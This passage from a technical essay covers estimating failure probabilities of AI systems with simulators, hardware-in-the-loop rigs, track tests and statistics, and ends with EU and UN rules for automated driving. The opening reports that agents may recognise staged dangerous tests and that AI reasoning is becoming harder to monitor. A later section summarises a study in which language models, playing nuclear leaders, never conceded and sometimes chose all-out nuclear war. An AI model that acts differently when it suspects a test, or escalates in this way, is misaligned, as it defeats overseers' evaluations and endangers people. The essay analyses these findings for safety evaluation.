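If r is 43%, the true rate is 1.75 times the measured one, a modest error for rare-event estimation, but if r is 99%, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. Agents may also recognize dangerous tests more often, because an easy chance to do serious harm can look staged. An average over all tests would then understate the error in the dangerous ones, where it matters most. More runs of the same tests don't correct this error, just as they don't correct for a falling load that the simulator leaves out.

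Watching agents in real use avoids the artificial setting, and developers often have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This only works if the reviewer can recognise dangerous behaviour. In its pre-deployment tests, the UK AI Security Institute found signs that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A failure count from real use may therefore also be too low, because some failures will have gone unnoticed.

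## Running the real AI software, computer or vehicle inside the simulation

Engineers can reduce simulator error by replacing simulated parts with real ones, starting with the AI software, then the onboard computer, and finally the whole vehicle. A real part produces its own errors, so nobody has to guess or fit an error model for it. But whatever remains simulated can still be wrong, and real hardware makes every run slower and more expensive.

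### From model to vehicle

In their review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. Model-in-the-loop testing uses computational models of both the driving logic and its surroundings. Software-in-the-loop testing uses the real driving software, which can run on any computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical hardware, usually the onboard computer. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a complete vehicle into partly or fully virtual surroundings.

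| Kind of test | What becomes real | Faults that first become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet | Design errors, such as a rule that brakes too late |
| Software-in-the-loop | The AI network and the code around it | The network's own mistakes, programming errors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer, a sensor or an actuator | Late results, reduced numerical precision, overheating, lost or mistimed sensor data |
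| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Steering, brakes, engine, wiring and power supply together | Slow actuators, parts that disturb one another |

According to the review, these labels don't specify which components are real. A "vehicle-in-the-loop" test, for example, may or may not use the vehicle's real camera. The review therefore describes each test by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its software.

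In a software-in-the-loop test described in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, Esen and Liao (2023) ran a neural object detector inside a simulated car park. The simulator generated the camera image, the detector turned it into a list of objects, and an emergency braking function used that list to stop the car for pedestrians. When the simulator placed an unfamiliar object, such as an animal, in the car's way, the detector usually failed to recognise it.

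One safety requirement limits how long the car may take to sense, plan and act. At the car's top speed of 2.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking takes only 0.56 metres, but half a second of computing adds another 1.4 metres. A desktop computer may finish the same calculation much sooner than the car's computer, so a software test can't show whether the car meets this requirement.

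### Faults that appear on the real computer

Many driving simulators stop the simulated world while the AI computes its next command, so a network that takes two seconds to react drives as well as one that takes 20 milliseconds. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in the CARLA simulator. They gave SimLingo, one of the best driving networks on a standard benchmark, only 500 milliseconds to produce each plan, less than it needed. Whenever a plan was late, the car kept following its last command. The car collided on 80% to 90% of routes, but the same network had no collisions in comparison runs with its normal camera view.

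The effect of a delay also depends on whether it leaves the car with an old command or an old image. Old commands did a lot of harm. When the researchers instead froze the camera image for up to one or three seconds at a time, but let the network keep planning with the current speed and position, the car could still correct its path and collisions stayed near their usual rate.

An engineer can add delay to an ordinary simulation. In the method described in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), if a result is n steps late, the simulator skips n decisions and repeats the old command for the next n + 1 frames. The engineer has to know the delay, however, and Huang and colleagues found that laboratory timings were a poor guide to it. Computing times for three of five networks differed by more than 10% between the laboratory and a full-size test car, even though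 both used the same type of graphics processor.

The network's computing time is only part of the delay. One network, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan in the car, within the 1.2-second limit. Preparing the images, waiting for the next frame and sending the result brought the typical total to 1.50 seconds. By the time the car used a plan, the image it was based on was typically 2.26 seconds old, and a car moving at 4 metres per second travels about nine metres in that time. DriveVA finished none of its five trips along a 143-metre route.

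Delay does not explain every failure in that experiment. Another network exceeded the limit by only 4 milliseconds and also finished none of its five trips, but the researchers consider that too small an excess to be the cause. A third network finished every trip with one second of added delay, but neither of its two trips with two seconds.

For safety estimates, the longest delays matter more than the average, as *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues in the case of racing cars. Suppose a computer normally takes 50 milliseconds to respond to a frame, but half a second for one frame in 10,000. The average hardly changes, but at 30 frames a second such a delay occurs about every six minutes, and a car on a motorway travels 15 metres during it.

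The onboard chip may also compute less precisely. To save time and power, engineers often convert a network's 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. *PhysDNet* (2026) reports that a simple conversion of a network that removes fog from camera images lowered image quality by about 1.5 decibels, or roughly 40% more squared error, within the range of fog used in training. This average doesn't show whether the conversion hides a pedestrian in a particular image, so the engineer needs to repeat the dangerous cases on the chip itself.

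Lower precision doesn't always save time, either. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that interpret brain signals. On a small onboard computer, preferring 8-bit arithmetic made one network 26% faster and another more than twice as slow. The slower one kept some of its calculations in 32-bit form, so the chip probably lost time converting numbers between the two formats.

Heat also slows computers, because a chip that gets too hot reduces its own speed. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) warns that a network which starts at 30 images a second may settle at a much lower rate. *ThermE* (2026) reports a three-hour run of a language model on a computer in a car boot. The chip reached about 96°C, and its graphics processor ran at around 40% of full speed. Response times varied but did not keep rising, because a controller was managing the load. A 30-second test from a cold start does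 not capture these effects. To include overheating in an estimate, the engineer has to first warm the computer to the temperatures it will reach in service.

Measuring equipment can interfere with the test. According to *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025), recording all of a car's data takes a large share of its computing power and may delay the driving software. The software can therefore run slower in a test car that records everything than in the car a customer buys.

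### One cycle of a hardware test

Take a camera that delivers 30 images a second and a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second. Each cycle of the test lasts 33 milliseconds, during which the car travels 0.67 metres:

1. The simulator renders the scene from the camera's position.
2. The test rig delivers the image, either on a screen in front of the real camera or as data sent straight to the computer.
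3. The onboard computer processes the image and decides, for example, to brake.
4. The rig reads the brake command from the cable that would carry it to the brakes.
5. The simulator calculates how far the car has moved and how much it has slowed, moves the other road users, and finishes before the next image is due.

The onboard computer may need more than one cycle to compute a command, and the simulation must keep running in the meantime. If the computer takes 150 milliseconds, a simulated car moving at 20 metres per second travels three metres under the old command, as a real car would. The simulator, however, must finish every cycle on time. If it is late, the simulated surroundings freeze while the onboard computer's clock keeps running, and this mismatch may cause a crash.

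*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that its platform can't guarantee strict repeatability, because the simulation occasionally slows down and the real vehicle's messages then arrive at the wrong simulated time. An engineer should record every missed deadline and repeat the affected runs with simpler graphics or a faster simulator. Discarding those runs could bias the estimate, because crowded scenes take longest to draw and may also be the most likely to end in a crash.

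Some variation in timing is real and belongs in the test. The rig in *From Code to Road* (2026) sends steering and acceleration commands every 20 milliseconds, while the camera captures five images a second on its own clock. A pedestrian who steps out between images can therefore go unseen for anywhere from almost no time to almost 200 milliseconds. A simulator that always starts the camera and the pedestrian together would test only one of these delays.

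Mistimed data can also make sensors give conflicting readings. *Physical AI* (2026) lists mismatched timestamps and lost messages among the communication faults of robots. If a car's camera and radar clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, and the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 30 metres per second, the two sensors' measurements of that vehicle's position differ by 1.5 metres.

### Screen, cable or software

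The simulated data can enter the system at several points. The later they enter, the more of the real system the test leaves out.

| Where the data enter | What the test bypasses |
|---|---|
| A screen in front of the camera | Real light and real distances |
| The computer's camera socket | The lens and image sensor as well |
| The perception software | The camera socket and image decoding as well |
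| The planner, as a list of objects | All of perception |

A screen keeps the whole camera in the test, but it can't match the brightness of a low sun, so the test won't show whether glare blinds the image sensor. The screen also takes time to refresh, which adds a delay that the real car doesn't have.

Sending data to the camera socket avoids both problems and gives the engineer control over every pixel, but the rig then has to imitate the camera. When the computer shortens a real camera's exposure, the next image is darker, and a rig that doesn't reproduce this change will hide any fault in the exposure control. The scene is synthetic whichever entry point the engineer chooses.

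A similar choice arises at the other end of the loop. The rig can read the steering command from the software and assume that the steering carries it out perfectly, or it can have a real steering motor carry out the command and measure the resulting angle.

### Why recordings are not enough

Replaying a recorded drive through the onboard computer is much simpler, since it needs no simulator. It tests timing, precision and the camera connection with real images. It can't show the effects of the system's actions, because the recording stays the same whatever the computer does.

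Suppose a network steers one degree too far to the left. In a replay, the next image still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there. On the road at 20 metres per second, the car would drift 35 centimetres to the left every second. After three seconds it would be a metre off course, and its view of the road might be unlike anything in the network's training data.

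Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how poorly replays of sensor recordings can predict driving. They applied 72 artificial disturbances, such as rain, blur and missing data, to camera and lidar recordings. They checked which disturbances a Volkswagen Passat's computers could generate fast enough for live use. They then applied those to the car's sensors as it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. The camera system was a network that steered directly from images, while the lidar system had separate perception and planning.

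| Disturbance | Effect on recordings | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Squared steering error 0.10 | Collision at the highest strength |
| Camera: raindrops | Squared steering error 0.80 | Completed at the highest strength |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three strengths |
| Lidar: randomly reduced points | 74% of detections kept | Completed at the highest strength |

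In both pairs, the car failed only under the disturbance that looked milder on recordings. During the lidar drives, the perception system briefly lost parked vehicles and then detected them again, which probably disrupted the planner more than a steady loss of detail would have. The study had 119 such drives, spread over many disturbances and strengths, so most combinations probably had only one drive, and chance may account for some of the mismatches.

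Huang and colleagues found the same problem in their test car. They trained one network further on local recordings, which reduced its error on other recordings from the same area. The original network had completed all five of its trips, but the retrained one drifted out of its lane on both trips it attempted.

### The cost of real time

A test with real hardware can't run faster than the hardware. One million runs of 30 seconds take 30 million seconds, or about 347 days on one rig running continuously. That many runs can measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with an error of 10%. If no run failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ per run.

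Setting up each run adds more time. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) assume that each run on their own rig takes two minutes to set up and ten minutes to carry out, or 200 hours for 1,000 runs. With two minutes of setup before each 30-second run, the million runs would take almost five years.

Running more rigs in parallel would shorten the 347 days. Yuan and Kurdahi say the hardware for their rig costs less than $5,000, so hardware for a hundred rigs would cost less than $500,000 and cut the time to about three and a half days. They estimate that a test car costs more than ten times as much as a rig, not counting insurance and safety staff.

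Importance sampling still works with real hardware, because the engineer can compute the weights without knowing the probability of each small delay in the computer. Splitting is much harder, because nobody can copy the exact state of a warm computer or a moving steering motor mid-run. The engineer would have to repeat the run from the beginning, and the hardware might not reach the same state.

### A neural runway detector

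In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and two colleagues from the aviation company Xwing tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The flight simulator X-Plane supplied the images, and the test used no aircraft hardware. The researchers varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect it.

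Their method builds a cheap statistical stand-in for the network, called a Gaussian process. From the images tested so far, it predicts the chance of failure at any other angle and distance, along with how uncertain that prediction is. Each round then tests three new images:

- one where the prediction is very uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly
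- one from the predicted failure region, with likely conditions chosen more often

All three choices favour conditions that are common in real landings, though the first two do so less as the rounds go on. After 333 rounds, the researchers divided the range of angles and distances into a grid of 500 by 500 points. The stand-in classified every point, and they added up the probability of the predicted failures:

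estimated failure probability = Σ d(x) g(x) / Σ d(x)

Here d(x) is how likely the conditions x are in service, and g(x) is 1 if the stand-in predicts a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images, but the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, because the method was designed to sample difficult images more often. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images, which gives a relative error of around 40%. The method's estimate settled after just over 400 images.

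Another experiment shows why the method needs all three choices. The researchers invented a problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, and allowed 90 tests. The estimate was off by 94% when the method used only the boundary choice, and by less than 4% when it used all three.

The saving here is modest, because plain sampling would need about 17,000 images for an error of 10%, which takes less than five hours at one image a second. The method is more worthwhile when each test is expensive or failures are much rarer. It is also hard to extend to more inputs, because a grid with 500 points for each input has 250,000 points for two inputs and 125 million for three. Weather, time of day and the choice of airport would each add an input.

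The estimate also depends heavily on how often each kind of approach occurs. The researchers assumed that approach angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, so 0.13% of approaches are steeper than 4.5 degrees. With a standard deviation of one degree, 6.7% would be, about 50 times as many. The paper recommends learning these frequencies from flight data, and flying some of the safe test points to compare the simulator with reality.

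The figure of 5.8 × 10⁻³ is a probability per image, not per landing. It could describe a detector that misses the runway throughout one approach in 170, or one that misses it briefly on most approaches. The test was also open-loop, meaning the network's output did not move the aircraft or affect the next image. Even so, the researchers reported that the work was supplementing the certification of an automated cargo aircraft with the American aviation regulator, alongside the standard software procedures.

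### Faults injected into a driving computer

Yuan and Kurdahi's rig runs the driving software on a small Nvidia computer made for robots and vehicles. A separate workstation runs CARLA, sends camera images over a network cable ten times a second and receives driving commands a hundred times a second. Their main aim is to have a language model write the test scenarios, but they also report reference results from tests that engineers prepared by hand.

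In one set of tests, the rig randomly withheld some of the camera images. The table shows how often the car completed its task.

| Images lost | Sharp bend | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

Losing one image in ten hardly affected following but made nearly half of the overtaking attempts fail. The percentages are consistent with 240 runs per entry, so differences this large are not due to chance.

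An engineer could also withhold images in a software test, but the second set of tests depended on the real processors. The researchers flipped individual bits in the registers where the processors hold numbers during a calculation, to imitate a memory or circuit fault. Depending on the bit, the error can disappear in rounding or turn a small number into a huge one. Errors in the control software, which sends commands to the steering and brakes, did the most harm. Errors in perception did the least, perhaps because the next camera image soon replaces a wrong result.

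These success rates apply only once a fault has occurred. To get the overall probability of failure from a fault, the engineer has to multiply the failure rate by how often the fault arises in service. If a car loses 5% of its images during one overtaking manoeuvre in 10,000, and 26% of those manoeuvres fail, the fault contributes 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per manoeuvre. Engineers can measure the 26% failure rate by deliberately injecting the fault on a rig, but this doesn't show how often the fault arises in service.

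The hardware in the loop can also be an actuator. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a learned controller that recovers a skidding car and steers it around obstacles. The controller succeeded in 81.8% of software-only tests. When the researchers had a motor turn a real steering wheel to the commanded angle and fed the measured angle back to the simulator, the success rate fell by 3.6 percentage points.

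They consider this a small loss, and it is small if the aim is to show that the controller works on real hardware. But it matters for a safety estimate, because the response of one component raised the failure rate from 18.2% to 21.8%, an increase of about a fifth. Distinguishing a difference of this size from chance takes nearly 1,000 runs of each kind.

### Openpilot and a Toyota on rollers

In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) put a whole car in the loop to test Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes many ordinary cars. They placed a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. An attachment also allowed the car to steer.

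CARLA generated the camera images and passed them directly to Openpilot. Openpilot's commands travelled through the car's own wiring to its real steering, engine and brakes. Every 10 milliseconds, the researchers read the wheel speeds and steering angle, calculated the car's new position and moved it in CARLA. The test did not use the camera or radar. Openpilot ran on a laptop next to CARLA, so the computing hardware was less realistic than in Yuan and Kurdahi's rig, which used an onboard type of computer.

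The researchers compared this with two cheaper tests. In the software version, CARLA's physics replaced the Toyota. In the version they call "model-in-the-loop", CARLA moved the car along a fixed path taken from an earlier vehicle run, and they recorded only the perception outputs of Openpilot's neural network. This differs from the review's definition of the term because the network was the real one.

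In the main test, a saloon or an ambulance stood 125 metres ahead, and Openpilot accelerated towards 30 miles per hour and then had to stop. The researchers repeated this five times for each of nine combinations of vehicle, weather and light. Many runs with the real Toyota ended in a collision or near-collision, while runs with the software version showed hardly any sign of danger. CARLA's car responded to commands much more sharply than the Toyota did.

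A real car therefore revealed a hazard that the software test had missed, though a simulated car with the Toyota's measured braking response might have crashed as well. The researchers gave CARLA's car the Toyota's weight and steering ratio, but they kept the wheelbase of a Tesla and other settings from an existing Openpilot tool.

The more the network overestimated the distance to the stopped vehicle, the closer the Toyota came to hitting it, with a correlation of −0.89 over 45 runs. The fixed-path test predicted the danger almost equally well: its average distance error for each of the nine combinations had a correlation of −0.90 with the Toyota's results. With only nine points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to −0.98.

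The Toyota results partly support the use of fixed-path tests, even though recordings predicted the Passat's driving poorly. The Toyota's failures had one main cause, an error in distance that the researchers could measure without letting the car react. There may be no single measurement that predicts failures caused by flickering detections or a slow drift out of the lane.

Because fixed-path tests require few resources, the researchers could then test 95 levels of fog and 333 positions of the sun. Perception worsened steadily once fog exceeded about 40% of the simulator's maximum, and they estimated that the Toyota would crash above about 60%. Perception was also poor when the sun was behind the car and to its right, apparently because of shadows from roadside pillars. These are predictions of danger rather than observed crashes of the Toyota. The simulated rain and fog affected only the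 images, so the rain did not make the road slippery.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The same approach works for language models, with the real model making the decisions and a program simulating everything else. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

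Payne also programmed accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. That player learned that it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

The games do provide evidence about how these models behave. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular crisis, so Payne can't completely separate the deadline's effect from that of the story.

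All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice through GPT-5.2 and once through Gemini. Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 had chosen lower levels of 950 and 725, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Counting outcomes would therefore rank GPT-5.2 as the more likely of the two to start such a war, even though it never deliberately chose one.

The number of games with accidents, 18, is even weaker evidence about the world, because it depends on the rule and on how long the games lasted. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore 31 choices. If each choice had a 5% chance of an accident, about 80% of games of that length would contain at least one. With a 1% chance, 27% would. The accident rate is an input to the simulation, like the one-in-a-million failure rates in Thipphavong's table.

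The deliberate choices don't give a real-world probability either. One deliberate war in 21 games is consistent with a rate from about 0.1% to 24%, even if every future game resembled these. Payne chose the crises to put the models under different kinds of pressure, not to match how often such crises happen. No human adviser or officer in the games could refuse an order. To estimate the probability of an accidental nuclear war, an analyst would need to know how often real crises occur, how often real commands go wrong and what part a model would play in the decision.

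## Combining simulation, hardware and real-world tests into one safety estimate

A manufacturer might have a million software runs, a thousand runs on a hardware rig and a few dozen on a test track. If its engineers divide the total number of crashes by the total number of runs, the estimated crash rate will depend almost entirely on the software runs and will include the simulator's errors. A better method is to use the rig and track runs to measure how inaccurate the software runs are.

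### Running the same scenario twice

Take a scenario drawn at random and run it once in the fast simulator and once with the real hardware. Let F be 1 if the fast run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, and let H be the same for the hardware run. Then:

p_real = p_fast + average of (H − F)

The average of F is p_fast, so the two cancel, and the equation holds however inaccurate the fast simulator is. However, it assumes the hardware result is correct. If the rig feeds the computer synthetic images, p_real is only the probability that the rig would measure, and the engineer also needs to compare the rig results with road or track tests.

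The engineer estimates p_fast from N cheap runs and the correction from n pairs. If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of the result is:

Var(F)/N + Var(H − F)/n

With a million simulator runs, the first term hardly matters. The second depends on how often the two runs of a pair disagree, either because the simulator misses a crash that happens on the hardware or because it produces a false alarm. When crashes are rare, Var(H − F) is roughly the probability of a missed crash plus the probability of a false alarm. Without the simulator, the variance per hardware run would be roughly the probability of a missed crash plus the probability of a crash in both runs. Pairing therefore helps only if shared crashes are more common than false alarms, which means that more than half of the simulated crashes must also happen on the hardware.

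Here are two invented simulators, each with 1,000 hardware runs and a very large number of fast ones:

| | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in both, per 1,000 scenarios | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Missed crashes, per 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| True crash probability | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Standard error, hardware alone | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
| Standard error, paired | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
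| Standard error, paired and scaled | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

With the poor simulator, the paired estimate is worse than throwing the simulator away. The last row shows the usual remedy, which is to trust the simulator only in part:

estimate = average of H − β × (average of F in the pairs − p_fast)

For rare crashes, the best β is close to the share of simulated crashes that are real, here 0.8 and 0.2. That share ranged from five in eight in Fremont and colleagues' track tests to zero in the 2025 tests with a small car. Statisticians call F a control variate. With the best β, it can't make the estimate worse, but an engineer who has seen only a handful of crashes won't know that β very well.

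The two runs of a pair also have to use the same random inputs. If the pedestrian steps out after eight seconds in one run and after twelve in the other, the results may be barely related, and subtracting one from the other mostly adds noise. On a track, it's easier to do the physical run first and then reproduce its actual timing in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did.

The variance formula can understate the uncertainty in a paired estimate. If all 1,000 pairs agree, the estimated correction and its estimated error are both zero. But by the rule of three, the simulator could still be missing crashes in up to 0.3% of scenarios. If p_fast is 10⁻⁶, the true crash probability could be about three thousand times as high and still be consistent with the data.

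The method extends to more than two kinds of test. An engineer could correct a million software runs with 10,000 pairs of software and hardware runs, then correct the result again with 100 pairs of hardware and track runs. Mathematicians call this multilevel Monte Carlo. It saves a lot of testing when the results at each level are close to those at the next. But even if all 100 track runs match their paired hardware runs, the two could still differ in 3% of scenarios.

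### Scenarios that the simulator calls safe

An engineer can also use the fast simulator to decide where the expensive runs should go. Suppose it flags 1% of scenarios as dangerous and calls the other 99% safe. The engineer draws 500 scenarios at random from each group and runs them on the hardware. This is stratified sampling, and the estimate adds up the groups according to their size:

p_real = 0.01 × P(crash | flagged) + 0.99 × P(crash | not flagged)

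In the flagged group, 40 of the 500 runs (8%) end in a collision, so the group contributes 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008 to the total, with a standard error of about 0.00012. It would take more than 50,000 plain hardware runs to get the same precision, even if every crash came from the flagged group.

None of the 500 runs in the other group ends in a collision, so the best estimate of its contribution is zero. But the 95% upper bound on the group's crash probability is 0.6%, which puts the upper bound on its contribution at 0.99 × 0.006 = 0.0059, about seven times the contribution of the scenarios flagged as dangerous. The upper bound on the total risk is then about 0.0067, and nearly all of it comes from the group with no observed collisions.

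More runs in the flagged group can't change this. Moving runs to the other group helps, but slowly:

| Runs in flagged group | Runs in unflagged group | Standard error of flagged contribution | Upper bound on unflagged contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.00012 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.00027 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.00086 | 0.0030 |

The bottom row shows what 1,000 plain random runs would give. Compared with that, the even split made the estimate much more precise but about doubled the upper bound. Bringing the unflagged bound down to 0.0008, equal to the flagged contribution, takes about 3,700 runs without a collision.

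The textbook rule for dividing up the runs makes things worse here. It assigns runs in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. After 500 runs without a crash, the measured standard deviation of the unflagged group is zero, so the rule assigns every further run to the flagged group. Those runs refine the flagged group's 0.0008 but leave the unflagged group's 0.0059 unchanged.

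If the simulator flagged 10% of scenarios instead of 1%, the unflagged group would probably be safer, but 500 clean runs would still only bound its contribution at 0.0054. To do better, the engineer needs a reason other than the simulator's output to believe that unflagged scenarios are safe. The engineer could replay recordings of unflagged situations through the real perception software, which takes far fewer resources than a full hardware run, and move every scenario with a long detection gap into the flagged group. This would identify scenarios with missed detections, but not those that are dangerous for other reasons, such as a load falling off a lorry.

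The engineer also has to choose the runs at random within each group. If the engineer picks the 500 most alarming flagged scenarios, 8% is too high for the group. If the engineer picks the unflagged scenarios that are easiest to set up on the rig, the bound of 0.6% doesn't apply to the other unflagged scenarios.

### A real car among simulated traffic

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to estimate a physical car's crash rate in this way. A real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on a motorway test track and an urban one in Michigan, while all the surrounding traffic was simulated. A computer tracked the car's position, moved the simulated vehicles around it and sent their positions to the car.

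The simulated drivers mostly followed a model of ordinary driving fitted to recorded traffic. At certain moments, a neural network raised the probability that one of them would make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. Importance weights then corrected the estimate for this increased probability.

To keep the weights from collapsing over a long drive, Feng and colleagues changed the simulated drivers' probabilities only at the few steps where a manoeuvre could matter. At every other step the probabilities stayed the same, so the ratio was exactly 1.

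They trained the network by reinforcement learning, where rarity was also an obstacle. Almost all the steps in a recorded drive have no bearing on a crash, and they add noise that obscures the few that do. The researchers removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" in the title refers to. They reported that the trained traffic made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, so a test that would otherwise take 100 million miles would need between 1,000 and 100,000 miles.

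They also describe the estimate as unbiased, which is true for the simulated traffic if the network never rules out a dangerous manoeuvre that the traffic model allows. Even then, the estimate can be inaccurate if the network rarely produces some kinds of crash, the problem that Arief and colleagues analysed. For a Michigan motorway, the estimate is unbiased only if the traffic model also has the right frequency of dangerous cut-ins, and recordings contain few of those. The car's cameras and lidar couldn't see the simulated vehicles, so the test included real steering, brakes and delays but none of the perception errors that other vehicles cause.

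The network has to learn from a stand-in for the car because training involves thousands of crashes. If the real car has different weaknesses, the simulated traffic will create the wrong situations to expose them, and the importance weights will vary more. Yang, Sun and colleagues proposed a correction in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. They use the completed test results to build control variates, as in the paired estimate, and fit them separately for scenarios with different numbers of critical moments. The correction needs no further tests, but the evidence for it comes from simulated overtaking, not track tests.

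### What the EU asks of a simulator

None of these estimators is compulsory. In the EU, the manufacturer chooses the method and must then convince an approval authority that its simulator can be trusted for that purpose. The rules for showing this are in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles. The Commission's 2026 amendment did not change that part.

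The authority can't grant approval on simulation alone. It must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, on a track or on the road. The tests for collisions with things in the lane cover 14 kinds of scenario, from a stationary car to a fallen bicycle. These tests can expose a bad system or a bad simulator, but they can't establish a low crash rate. Even if the authority ran each scenario ten times without a collision, and the runs were a random sample of real traffic, those 140 runs would only show that the crash probability per run is below about 2%.

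Part 4 then sets out a credibility assessment, the documented case that the simulator is good enough for a stated use. Its outcome is an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator. The main steps are these:

1. Describe the whole toolchain, what it is for, its assumptions and its known limits.
2. Record the data behind each model, how the engineers calibrated it, and who validated and used it.
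3. Check the code and estimate the numerical errors, such as rounding.
4. Vary the parameters to find out which ones affect the results most.
5. Compare the simulator with reality, using chosen measures such as detection rate or time-to-collision.
6. Work out how uncertain the results are, and add a safety margin.

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". It must also keep every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for the approval and be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. Random models must be repeatable on demand. This requirement would have been hard to meet with the CARLA tests, which were not repeatable.

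Some of these steps address problems that other parts of the field tend to skip. The fourth is the kind of sensitivity analysis that singled out Thipphavong's transponder failure rate. In the sixth, the manufacturer has to consider uncertainty in the inputs, the fitted parameters and the model's structure, for example by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. It should also separate irreducible randomness from uncertainty that better data would reduce, which is close to the distinction between sampling error and simulator error.

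But Part 4 contains no numbers. The manufacturer picks the measures, sets the threshold for agreement between simulation and reality, and decides the size of the safety margin. In the stratified example, a margin that covered the unflagged scenarios would multiply the estimate by about eight. A manufacturer that looked only at the scatter among its flagged runs might add 30%. Either margin could be reported under the same heading of the handbook.

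The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to perform the same way in scenarios outside the validated set. This requirement is very hard to meet as written because no selection of scenarios can guarantee it, as the small car's hard obstacles showed. An honest manufacturer will probably read it as a reason to define a narrow envelope, but others could read it as permission to extrapolate.

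The authority reviews the documents, may run physical tests of the complete toolchain, and decides how thorough these checks are. The rules allow validating the integrated system as a whole, each part separately, or a mixture of the two. Validating the parts separately is easier, but the parts of a driving system can each look accurate and still fail when combined.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two matching texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that tracks these negotiations, records that it was established that day with the votes of the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven others. The regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. As NHTSA's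 *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains for the United States, each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give written notice if it concludes that it can't.

The other is a draft UN Regulation, number 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will then enter into force only if no more than a fifth of them have objected. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the new rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

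Both texts put less weight on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. According to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. The draft did say that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but this aim is not a rate that anyone could estimate. According to UN News, the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. To use that as a criterion, someone still has to specify the human driver, the roads and the kind of crash.

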